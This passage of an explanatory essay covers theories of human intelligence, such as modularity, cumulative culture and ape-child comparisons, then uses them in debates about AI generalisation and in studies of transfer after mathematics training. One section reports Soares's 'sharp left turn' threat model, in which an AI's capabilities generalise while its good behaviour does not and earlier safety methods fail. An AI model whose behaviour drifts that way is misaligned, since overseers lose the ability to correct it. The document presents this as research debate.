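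Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is the same.

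Cosmides attributed the difference to a mental system that evolved to detect cheats. Critics answered that the rules differ in other ways, since one describes some cards while the other tells people what they may do. People also reason well about safety rules, where nobody is cheating. Tooby and Cosmides attribute that to another specialised system, but if each success is explained by another system, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

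A mind made of modules should have uneven abilities, handling modern problems well only when they resemble ancestral ones. The apprentice has no module for footbridges. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people improvise far more than other animals do, and hold that this requires many specialised systems working together. The main thing to explain is then how these systems work together.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. Theorists have proposed cheat detection, imitation, grammar, geometry and several other abilities as the key to human thought, usually choosing one from their own field. These cannot all be the key, and we cannot simply combine the theories, because each holds that humans are special in only one respect.

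### Letting the systems talk

The archaeologist Steven Mithen and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke both suggest that humans began with separate mental systems that later became able to share information. Mithen infers this from ancient objects. Early humans made fine stone tools and must have known a lot about animals, but for a very long time they don't seem to have combined the two kinds of knowledge to design, for example, different weapons for different prey. Later people did, and they also carved figures that were half human and half lion. Mithen calls the ability to combine knowledge from different areas cognitive fluidity.

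Spelke starts from infants, who seem to have separate systems for objects, places, numbers and other people. Many animals have similar ones. In a well-known experiment, she and Linda Hermer hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, turned young children around until they lost their bearings, and let them search. A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so its shape leaves two possible corners. One wall was blue, and adults used it to choose the right corner, but the children went to both corners equally often because they used the room's shape and ignored its colour.

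Spelke proposed that phrases such as "left of the blue wall" allow people to combine shape and colour. She and her colleagues found that adults also ignored the blue wall if they had to repeat a recording aloud while they searched. Other researchers have since weakened the case by showing that children do use the coloured wall in a larger room, and that some monkeys and fish can combine shape and colour without language.

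The apprentice's rule about beams is an example of what such exchange would make possible. It attaches an exact number to a physical object through its shape, and she learned it in words and symbols. If this account is right, people should struggle with ideas that cross between systems until they have the language for them, and then improve fairly quickly. Language may not be the only way to connect the systems, but it is clearly a very good one. A mind that can combine any idea with any other is already general in an important sense, so this account does not imply that the joined-up mind is still a set of special systems.

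### New skills in old circuits

Reading shows most clearly how schooling can build a skill that evolution did not. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so nobody has inherited a brain system for reading. Yet practised readers of every script use much the same small region on the underside of the left half of the brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's explanation, which he calls neuronal recycling, is that this region already helped to recognise objects, and learning to read repurposes part of it for recognising letters.

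In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read. The better people read, the more strongly this region responded to written words, and its response to faces was slightly weaker. The visual system also keeps a habit that is older than reading. It tends to treat mirror images as the same thing, because a cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right. Children who are learning to write therefore often confuse b and d, and school has to undo the habit.

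A child learning to read can already speak, see and learn from a teacher. School teaches the letters and the idea that words consist of separate sounds, then provides enough practice to make the link between letters and sounds automatic. Arithmetic appears to work in a similar way. Babies and monkeys can tell a larger quantity from a smaller one, and number symbols make this rough sense exact. The neuronal recycling hypothesis predicts that a new skill will be easier to learn the better it fits an older brain circuit, and that learning it may make the circuit worse at what it did before.

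Dehaene's recycling hypothesis doesn't explain why humans recycle brain circuits so much more than other species do. Monkeys also have circuits for recognising objects and judging quantities, but they don't invent spelling. To explain the difference, Dehaene proposes that humans have a special talent for symbols, which brings back the question that recycling was meant to answer.

Reading is a fast, automatic skill with its own place in the brain, yet people acquire it through schooling. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, concludes that a specialised skill in an adult is not proof that the specialisation was inherited. She suggests that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds may also be "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking that children acquire from the people around them. In her view, genes contribute a friendlier temperament, more attention to other people and stronger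 general learning.

Some of Heyes's evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language starting in the late 1970s. Its first users had few signs for thinking or believing, and as adults they did badly on tests of recognizing that someone else holds a false belief. They improved after learning such signs from younger users. If Heyes is right, thinking tools of this kind should differ between cultures and disappear if a generation fails to pass them on.

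On Heyes's account, the apprentice has inherited much more from engineers than a formula. She has also learned to draw the forces on a diagram, to distrust her first answer and to make the beam several times stronger than the calculation requires. Heyes can explain why engineering is so recent, but skills that appear early in childhood are harder for her to explain, because a younger child has had less time to learn them.

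### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to test children before school had changed them. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, toddlers should do better than apes at everything. If humans have special skills for learning from others, toddlers should be ahead on social tasks but still level on physical ones.

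The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. In the ten physical tasks, they had to keep track of a reward as cups moved, judge quantities, or work out from a rattle which cup was full. In the six social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what an experimenter was trying and failing to do. The whole set took each participant three to five hours over several days.

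| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a noise to find the reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Judging which tool will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to show the experimenter a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

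The social result holds even without the huge difference in copying, because children were also well ahead in communication and in understanding others' aims and attention. The tie on physical tasks is more fragile because it depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant attempted only once. If we leave that task out and average the rest the same way, the children score about 73% and the chimpanzees about 67%.

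Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children were better at the three causal tasks that required a judgement before anyone touched anything. They allow that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Such an understanding would help in engineering, because nobody can see the forces in a beam. But the researchers suspect that people first evolved this ability to understand each other and only later applied it to the physical world.

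The comparison is difficult because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and some were 21, while the toddlers were two and a half. The chimpanzees were therefore much closer to their adult abilities, so equal scores could hide a large difference in how fast the two groups will improve. Testing older children would not solve this, because they would have had years of language and teaching.

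The participants' upbringings also differed. The apes had grown up in close contact with human keepers and lived in unusually rich surroundings for captive animals, while the children had lived with their own parents and had been talking for about a year. A human experimenter tested every participant, which might have favoured the children on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference when another ape replaced the human, and that the apes were bolder than the children during testing.

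Finally, part of the contrast between physical and social scores may come from the design of the tests. Participants could get some answers right by guessing in 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones, and guessing makes differences look smaller. With two cups, an animal that knows the answer half the time will score 75%, while one that never knows it will score 50%, so a 50-point difference in knowledge becomes a 25-point difference in scores.

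### A larger capacity for everything

Cantlon and Piantadosi think humans have an advantage in nearly all mental skills, and that researchers missed it by looking for one special skill. They call this advantage information capacity, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96.

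Finding the odd wooden block has little to do with cheats, grammar or other minds, so a theory about any of those would not predict the result. Humans are also better at remembering sequences. They took 30 trials to learn to tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy, while macaques took 400. Chimpanzees come closest in a task where numerals flash on a screen and the player must touch their locations in order. After a year of practice, they did about as well as people on five numerals, but on six they scored 65% and people scored 80%.

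Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a small increase in memory can make a new kind of thinking possible. A learner that can hold only three items may see A, B, A, but cannot discover that the pair AB repeats, because this takes at least four, so it can only memorise what it sees. In their computer model, hardly any sequence had a rule shorter than the sequence itself until the learner could hold more than four or five items. This is the same kind of compression that let the learner of sums stop storing every answer, but here it requires a minimum amount of memory.

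The same limit could explain why apes struggle with long sentences and complicated tools. One study raised a child and a bonobo with similar language experience. At about two, the bonobo could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but had trouble when asked to hand over two foods at once. Animals also rarely use one tool to make another, which a bridge builder does constantly. The apprentice has to consider load, span, width and depth together. If she could hold only two in mind, she could not see how all four trade off. Writing them down helps, and Cantlon and Piantadosi see writing as a way of extending capacity.

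Their theory fits the toddlers less well. If capacity matters everywhere, the children should also have been better at following moved cups and adding quantities, yet the chimpanzees beat them at both. Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat the claim that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, when the child's capacity overtakes the ape's. That would explain the physical scores, but the children in Herrmann's study were under three and still copied solutions over eight times as often as the chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that learning from someone else is unusually demanding because the learner has to keep up with the demonstrator. This may help explain the copying, but following another person's gaze takes little memory, and the children did that about twice as often as the chimpanzees.

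The trial counts also measure more than capacity. Children can describe the objects to themselves in words, and they learn faster still when somebody explains the task. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, and that nobody has yet tested whether it causes the differences they describe. But they have shown that researchers studying one special skill have to rule out a general advantage before they can credit the skill.

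### How narrow was the selection?

Humans show that natural selection can produce engineers without ever rewarding engineering. Wallace was rightly surprised by this, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it.

However, foraging was more varied than chess. One armadillo hunt requires more kinds of knowledge than a lifetime of chess, and people who moved to a new region had to learn new plants, animals and weather. A learner trained on one task may face none of this variety. The human case therefore shows that minds can learn a field that was missing from their training, such as engineering, but not that training on one kind of task would have been enough.

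The theories also disagree about what made the breadth possible. Cantlon and Piantadosi credit a general capacity, which is a version of the common core, though simpler than the set of deep thinking patterns Yudkowsky has in mind. Pinker, Mithen and Spelke credit the combination of older parts. Heyes gives much of the credit to culture, and *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that the need to pass on culture drove the evolution of advanced thinking.

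None of these causes seems to be enough alone. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, so a person without teachers would not be able to build even a footbridge. But apes raised among people and trained for years in symbols still do not reach the level of a three-year-old in language. The evidence most plausibly suggests that children start with an unusual readiness to learn from others and soon add a larger general capacity, which lets them use what they learn in ways their teachers never showed them. How much each contributes is still unknown, because researchers cannot raise children without culture to test it.

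## Whether human ability rose gradually or in a jump

Researchers can't test the mental abilities of extinct species, but they can estimate brain size from skulls and infer some abilities from tools. Brains grew gradually over about seven million years, whereas most human technology appeared in the last few thousand years.

### What the skulls show

Hominins are humans and all the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains of roughly 350 to 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the Lucy skeleton, had about 450 a little over three million years ago. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, averaged around 900, and people today have about 1,350.

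In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 fossil individuals and found that brains grew within species, after allowing for body size, and that this growth explains the overall increase. Knowing how many times a lineage had split into new species did not help to predict brain size. A list of averages makes the growth look as if it happened in steps, and some researchers have argued that it came in bursts separated by long periods of little change. If so, late members of a species should usually have had brains no larger than early members, which is not what the study found.

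The growth also sped up. Brains grew slowly within early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster within our own species, and fastest among Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues note that this fits a feedback in which larger brains and culture, technology or language promoted each other, although skulls alone aren't enough to confirm it. Body weight estimates were missing for 184 of the 285 individuals, so the researchers filled in plausible values from the same species. The pattern held when they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different values and family trees.

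The human brain is mostly a larger version of an ordinary primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* notes that this proportion is similar to that of most mammals. *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates that the chimpanzee cortex has 8 billion neurons and the gorilla cortex about 9 billion. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with 86 billion neurons, and is remarkable only for having that many.

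One possible exception is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who found that it makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. If the human neocortex is three times as large as the chimpanzee's, the human prefrontal cortex is about five times as large. We can also learn little from neuron counts about how the cells connect, so two brains could follow the same scaling rules and still think differently.

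### What the tools show

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the point at which toolmaking became too complicated for one individual to invent. They counted the steps needed to make each tool, then compared these counts with those for tools that nobody had learned to make from earlier generations. The comparison tools came from chimpanzees and other primates, people with no experience of working stone, and random flaking (Arizona State University, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). These tools took one to six steps to make.

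ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that until about 1.8 million years ago, hominin tools took two to four steps to make, so one individual could have invented them. Over the next 1.2 million years they took up to seven, only slightly above the baseline for tools made without cumulative culture. After about 600,000 years ago the number rose rapidly to as many as 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that people began to rely on cumulative culture around then.

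The baseline may be a little low, because a beginner in an experiment has much less time to practice than someone who works stone for life. The exact date is uncertain, but a few extra years of practice would hardly account for an 18-step tool. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar date on other grounds. It places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to make tools that modern volunteers find difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching. One example is a stone-pointed spear, whose parts have to be prepared separately and then joined with adhesive. Some archaeologists put the start of cumulative culture as early as 2.6 million years ago, but *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* disputes that the first stone flakes required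 cultural transmission.

*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists 103 innovations, from stone hammers to fish hooks, with the date when each is first well established. Sorting the list by date gives the following pattern.

| Period | New innovations | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 150,000 years |
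| 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | 33 | 15,000 years |
| Last 100,000 years | 52 | 1,900 years |

Some of this acceleration may be an illusion. Wood and leather rot, so older inventions are more likely to have disappeared, and archaeologists chose which innovations to count. Colagè and d'Errico point out that some African foragers today, whose minds are as modern as anyone's, leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour, so a lack of symbolic objects is weak evidence that people lacked the ability to make them. But they cite a study that tested whether poor preservation could explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that the increase was real.

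The largest changes came later still. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and doing modern experimental science about 400 years ago. If our species is 300,000 years old, farming takes up the last 4% of its history and experimental science about the last 0.1%. Brains did not get larger over that time, and people in several parts of the world invented farming independently, so a genetic improvement in intelligence is unlikely to explain these changes.

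### How cumulative culture turns small changes into large ones

A simple model shows how ability could jump even if minds barely changed. Suppose a group keeps a fraction *f* of its skills from one generation to the next and invents one new skill per generation. If it has *S* skills, it loses (1 − *f*) × *S* of them each generation. Its stock of skills grows until this loss equals the one skill it gains, at *S* = 1/(1 − *f*).

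A group that keeps half its skills each generation ends up with 2 skills, one that keeps 90% ends up with 10, and one that keeps 99% ends up with 100. The third group is no more inventive than the others and only slightly better than the second at passing skills on, yet it ends up with ten times as many. The increase also takes a long time. Starting from nothing, a group that keeps 99% needs 69 generations to reach 50 skills and about 229 to reach 90. At 25 years per generation, that is around 1,700 and 5,700 years. An archaeologist could therefore find a large increase in technology thousands of years after the small change that made it possible.

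This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what happened. Real skills differ in difficulty, and people forget the hard ones first. No group has a fixed *f*, either. A commenter in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* mentions the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's examples of isolated groups that became too small and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats.

Accurate transmission also matters a great deal in more detailed models. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) found that it was the main driver of cumulative culture in their model, that combining existing skills mattered more than modifying them, and that entirely new inventions hardly mattered. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a simulation with a threshold. When most individuals already learned from each other, large brains and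 heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once transmission fidelity passed 0.85. When most learned alone, which is a more plausible starting point, fidelity had to be close to 1. The simulation may exaggerate this threshold because some of its assumptions put social learning at a disadvantage. But such a barrier would help explain why many animals learn from each other and so few build up complicated technology.

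Accurate copying alone does not explain why progress kept speeding up, because in the simple model even a group that loses nothing adds only one skill per generation. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) argue that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth and that culture must also make people more creative. Combining skills is one way this could happen, since 10 skills can form 45 pairs while 100 can form 4,950.

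We can add this to the simple model. Suppose that each generation a group keeps 95% of its skills, invents one from scratch, and develops a few more from the skills it already has. If every 100 existing skills lead to 4 new ones, the group in effect keeps 99% of its skills, and the total settles at 100. If people build on existing skills slightly more, so that every 100 lead to 6 new ones, the total grows by more than 1% per generation without limit.

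This process can also produce techniques that nobody fully understands. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. A clever cook who skipped a few steps that seemed useless would not notice the mistake when eating the food, because cyanide can do serious harm over time in amounts too small to taste. In such a case, people do better to copy faithfully than to trust their own reasoning.

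### The dispute over the chimpanzee gap

Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about what this implies about thinking. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky expects AI to need a sharp transition in how it thinks mainly because humans went through one after their lineage split from the chimpanzees'.

Christiano answers that selection favoured chimpanzees that could find food, mates and allies in the forest, not ones that were good at technology. Quite simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology but never spread, because they offered little benefit. Once such abilities became useful to our ancestors, selection could improve them quickly. Developers, by contrast, have tried to make AI useful from the start, so they are less likely to leave such easy improvements unused for long.

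In a more specific version of this argument, Ngo doubts that humans acquired fundamentally new ways of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and had little time to diverge. He points instead to three differences: humans have bigger brains, they grow up in a rich culture, and they have many small adaptations of motivation and attention that help them learn from others, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists other possible adaptations that would have made cultural transmission more accurate, including joint attention, tolerance of other people and the ability to understand what they are thinking.

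Ngo thinks these small adaptations explain most of the gap, because without them chimpanzees do not apply their general intelligence to the skills we value. He predicts that chimpanzees with the same adaptations, raised in an equally rich culture, could do a range of jobs, mostly manual work but perhaps also operating machinery. Humans have raised a few chimpanzees, such as Washoe, who learned some sign language. Ngo finds the results moderately impressive but very uncertain, because there have been few attempts and the researchers may have been too willing to see success. He also thinks it is unfair to compare ordinary chimpanzees with educated humans. Children who grew up without human contact would be a fairer comparison, except that abuse or earlier disabilities may also have harmed them.

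Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety research who commented on the draft, cited the physicist David Deutsch's remark that apes cannot imitate sounds. This fits Ngo's claim that chimpanzees lack adaptations for learning from others, but it also means that raising a chimpanzee in a family cannot test his prediction, because the chimpanzee gets the culture without the adaptations. A more serious problem for Ngo's view is that chimpanzees learned Cantlon and Piantadosi's odd-one-out task much more slowly than young children did. The task requires little from culture except perhaps language, so chimpanzees seem to lack more than an interest in learning from others.

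In another thought experiment, Ngo imagines a species that has only a chimpanzee's general intelligence but is as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to forests. He claims this species would be superhuman at scientific research, even in new areas. If so, humans may be good at science despite having minds poorly suited to it, and a machine could surpass them without any deeper kind of thinking. Ngo admits the example is strange and may not add much. He expects Yudkowsky to reply that Ngo overestimates how general a chimpanzee's thinking is.

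Beth Barnes suggested another way a small difference between species could have a large effect. Humans may be just intelligent enough for their cleverest members to keep culture accumulating. A larger population then produces more exceptional individuals, who drive culture further. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object that members of one species interbreed and so cannot differ much in intelligence. Barnes answered that chance differences in how individuals develop might still be large.

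The archaeological record fits Ngo's view better, although it does not rule out Yudkowsky's. Technology sped up around 600,000 years ago and again within the last 100,000 years, whereas a single change in thinking should have produced one great surge. Farming and science followed without any sign of a new kind of brain. An important change in thinking could still have started the process, since skulls would not reveal it. But a large leap in what people can do does not require a comparably large leap in the mind. One commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* goes too far the other way by claiming that humans and chimpanzees are equally intelligent as individuals.

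### Evolution and training

Even if humans did make a leap, AI need not make the same one. Ngo argues that developers train AI on human culture from the beginning, so later systems cannot gain much from discovering it. A language model can read about calculus in its first days of training, whereas hominins had no one to learn it from for millions of years. Another commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that anyone could have got much out of a GPT model in 1950, even with the necessary computers and code, because there was no internet to train it on.

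Evolution and neural network training also differ in what passes from one stage to the next. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that this bottleneck forces each child to learn afresh. A neural network does not face it during training.

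Gradient descent also works differently from natural selection. Selection can only favour or eliminate whole organisms, and it acts on the genes that build a brain, not on what that brain has learned. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so in some ways it resembles learning during a lifetime more than evolution. A developer's choice of network design and training method is closer to what evolution did.

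These differences make the human case a poor guide to when AI will improve, but not all of them suggest that progress will be slow. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science, so it should be easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one as good as Einstein at the things people evolved to do. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, though he thought Ngo would overestimate how much the two abilities can differ. Carl Shulman, another researcher who read Ngo's draft, pointed out that things other than culture can also magnify a small improvement. If a chain of reasoning has 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right about 90% of the time. An AI that makes slightly fewer mistakes might therefore suddenly manage much longer projects, even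 if it already knows everything people have written down.

### The sharp left turn

In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (July 2022), Soares uses the human case to support a forecast about AI. He expects some AI eventually to generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this change in AI the "sharp left turn". He worries mainly that an AI's good behaviour will not generalise as far as its abilities do, so methods that kept it safe before the change will stop working.

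Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution changes genes once a generation, while a brain learns throughout its life. Even a brain that adjusted itself only once a second would make almost a billion adjustments in thirty years. Before cumulative culture, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass much of it on, learning began to accumulate across generations, and progress sped up sharply.

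To repeat evolution's inefficiency, developers would have to train a network, delete it, keep only a few notes on how to build the next one, and start again. They don't do this, so Pope sees no reason to expect an AI to make the same leap for the same reason. He allows that progress could speed up sharply if AI took over much of AI research or began to seek out its own training data. But he thinks people should argue for those possibilities without relying on human evolution.

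Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied later that year that AI could make a sudden leap by a different route, and that people were already working on both of the routes Pope allowed. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research has since made the first of those routes more concrete. The estimate supports the expectation of rapid progress but not the argument from evolution, because researchers can measure the speed-up without comparing humans with chimpanzees.

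Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, defended more of the comparison in 2025. He argued that humans together created language, farming and science with no outside teacher, while language models got much of their knowledge from human writing. An AI that could produce new ideas, recognise the good ones and keep building on them would be doing what humans did, but much faster. Pope's objection has less force against such a system, because the comparison is then with people learning over many generations, not with evolution changing their genes.

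Today's models still have part of the problem that culture solved for humans, because they don't learn permanently from ordinary use. A thousand copies of a model may each work out how to fix a particular machine, but most of what they learned will disappear when their sessions end unless notes or later training preserve it. If developers found a reliable way for every copy to keep and share what it learned, abilities could increase quickly without any single copy becoming a better thinker.

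## What training in one domain carries over to others

Sharing what every copy of a model learned would help most if learning one kind of work also made the model better at others. Learning to repair machines, for example, may or may not make a model better at designing them. Researchers can test this by training a model in one domain and measuring it in others, though almost all start with a model that already knows something about every subject.

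### A short history

People have called several earlier systems general, sometimes meaning the training method and sometimes the trained network. In AlphaZero (2017), only the training method was general, because each game had a separate network.

DeepMind's Gato, presented in 2022, was a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned them by imitating recordings, many made by specialised systems. It was general in that it had many skills, but it was less clearly good at learning new ones. When the researchers held back a few tasks, training on the rest helped Gato learn some of the held-back tasks, but not the Atari game Boxing.

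DeepMind's XLand agents, from 2021, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated three-dimensional worlds, where they played about 700,000 automatically generated games. They could then play many new games without further training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Their ability generalized, but only to games made from the same kinds of objects and goals.

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were also general, although they were trained only to predict text. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do short sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. But while the training objective was narrow, the data was broad. The internet contains translations, quizzes and worked sums, so a model that learns to predict internet text has in effect been trained on all of these tasks.

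Of these systems, only AlphaZero had narrow training for each network, and its networks stayed narrow.

### Training a model only on mathematics

Developers now train language models heavily on mathematics. Huan and colleagues tested whether this improves other abilities by comparing more than 20 publicly available reasoning models with their base models. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning such as programming and science, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. Gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation, regardless of model size or family.

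The audited models also differed in their data and much else. The team's controlled experiment, which showed how imitation can cause forgetting, avoided these differences by training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Two copies learned to imitate a larger Qwen model, one from its long reasoning and the other from its shorter answers. The team trained the third with reinforcement learning.

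| Test | Base model | Imitating long reasoning | Imitating short answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
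| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

The most striking result is in programming. The copy trained by reinforcement learning gained almost 11 points on LiveCodeBench without practising on any programming problems, while both copies trained by imitation lost points. The individual scores are safer to use than the averages, because Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning copy on the four tests of other reasoning, but the scores they list for it average about 51.

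They attribute the difference to how much each method disturbs the model. On mathematics problems, the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 units on their measure after reinforcement learning and by about 20 after imitation. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how readily the model used words that connect steps in an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense because a model that learns from its own attempts strengthens text it was already fairly likely to write, whereas one that imitates has to reproduce another model's text word by word.

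The team's Transferability Index, which divides percentage gains elsewhere by those in mathematics, can be badly misleading. For other reasoning, the copy that imitated short answers scored +741.5, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored only +79.6. The first copy's scores rose by an average of about 134% on other reasoning and only 18% in mathematics, a ratio of more than 7. The second copy improved at least as much on other reasoning, but its index was far lower because its mathematics gain was nearly ten times as large. The index would also show positive transfer for a model that got worse at both, because a negative number divided by a negative number is positive.

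Percentage gains are also misleading when the base model starts with a very low score. The first copy scored lower than the base model on two of the four tests of other reasoning. Almost all of its average gain came from ACPBench, a planning test, where the base model scored 10.7 and the copy scored 69.3.

### Studies that found little transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere.

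Those averages cover very different cases. A 7-billion-weight programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere. The 14-billion-weight model from the same series gained about 25 points in its own domain and 24 elsewhere. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how narrow training affects other domains.

The team then trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects). Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own domain, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse there. The mathematics copy got better at programming, but its scores fell by more on the knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that training carries over between domains only when they need similar patterns of reasoning, as mathematics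 and programming do.

The third copy is harder to fit into this explanation. It got significantly better at mathematics but significantly worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects it had practised. The researchers suggest that reasoning in those subjects includes most of what mathematics requires. However, it is hard to say that a skill carried over if the training did not improve it. The copy may instead have learned something useful for tests in general, such as when to stop reasoning and give an answer.

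Hu and colleagues also say that the weak transfer does not depend on the base model. In both base models they trained on mathematics, the gain inside mathematics exceeded the gain outside it by about five points. But outside mathematics, the original small model lost 1.8 points while the second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 1.4, a difference that matters a great deal when deciding whether to train on mathematics.

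A small model might have too little capacity to reuse what it learns, so larger ones could do better. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, each by reinforcement learning on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models kept improving on unfamiliar mathematics, from school word problems to competition questions. Their programming and science scores rose only slightly, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house.

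The puzzle result is surprising because, to a person, logic puzzles look more like mathematics than programming does. A model may use unrelated methods to solve tasks that seem related to us. But Tan and colleagues used only one test for each of these other domains, with 200 questions or fewer. If a model gets about half of 200 questions right, its score has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss a small gain.

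### The same lessons in two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT identically, using reinforcement learning on 48,000 of the mathematics problems from the earlier controlled experiment.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
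| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

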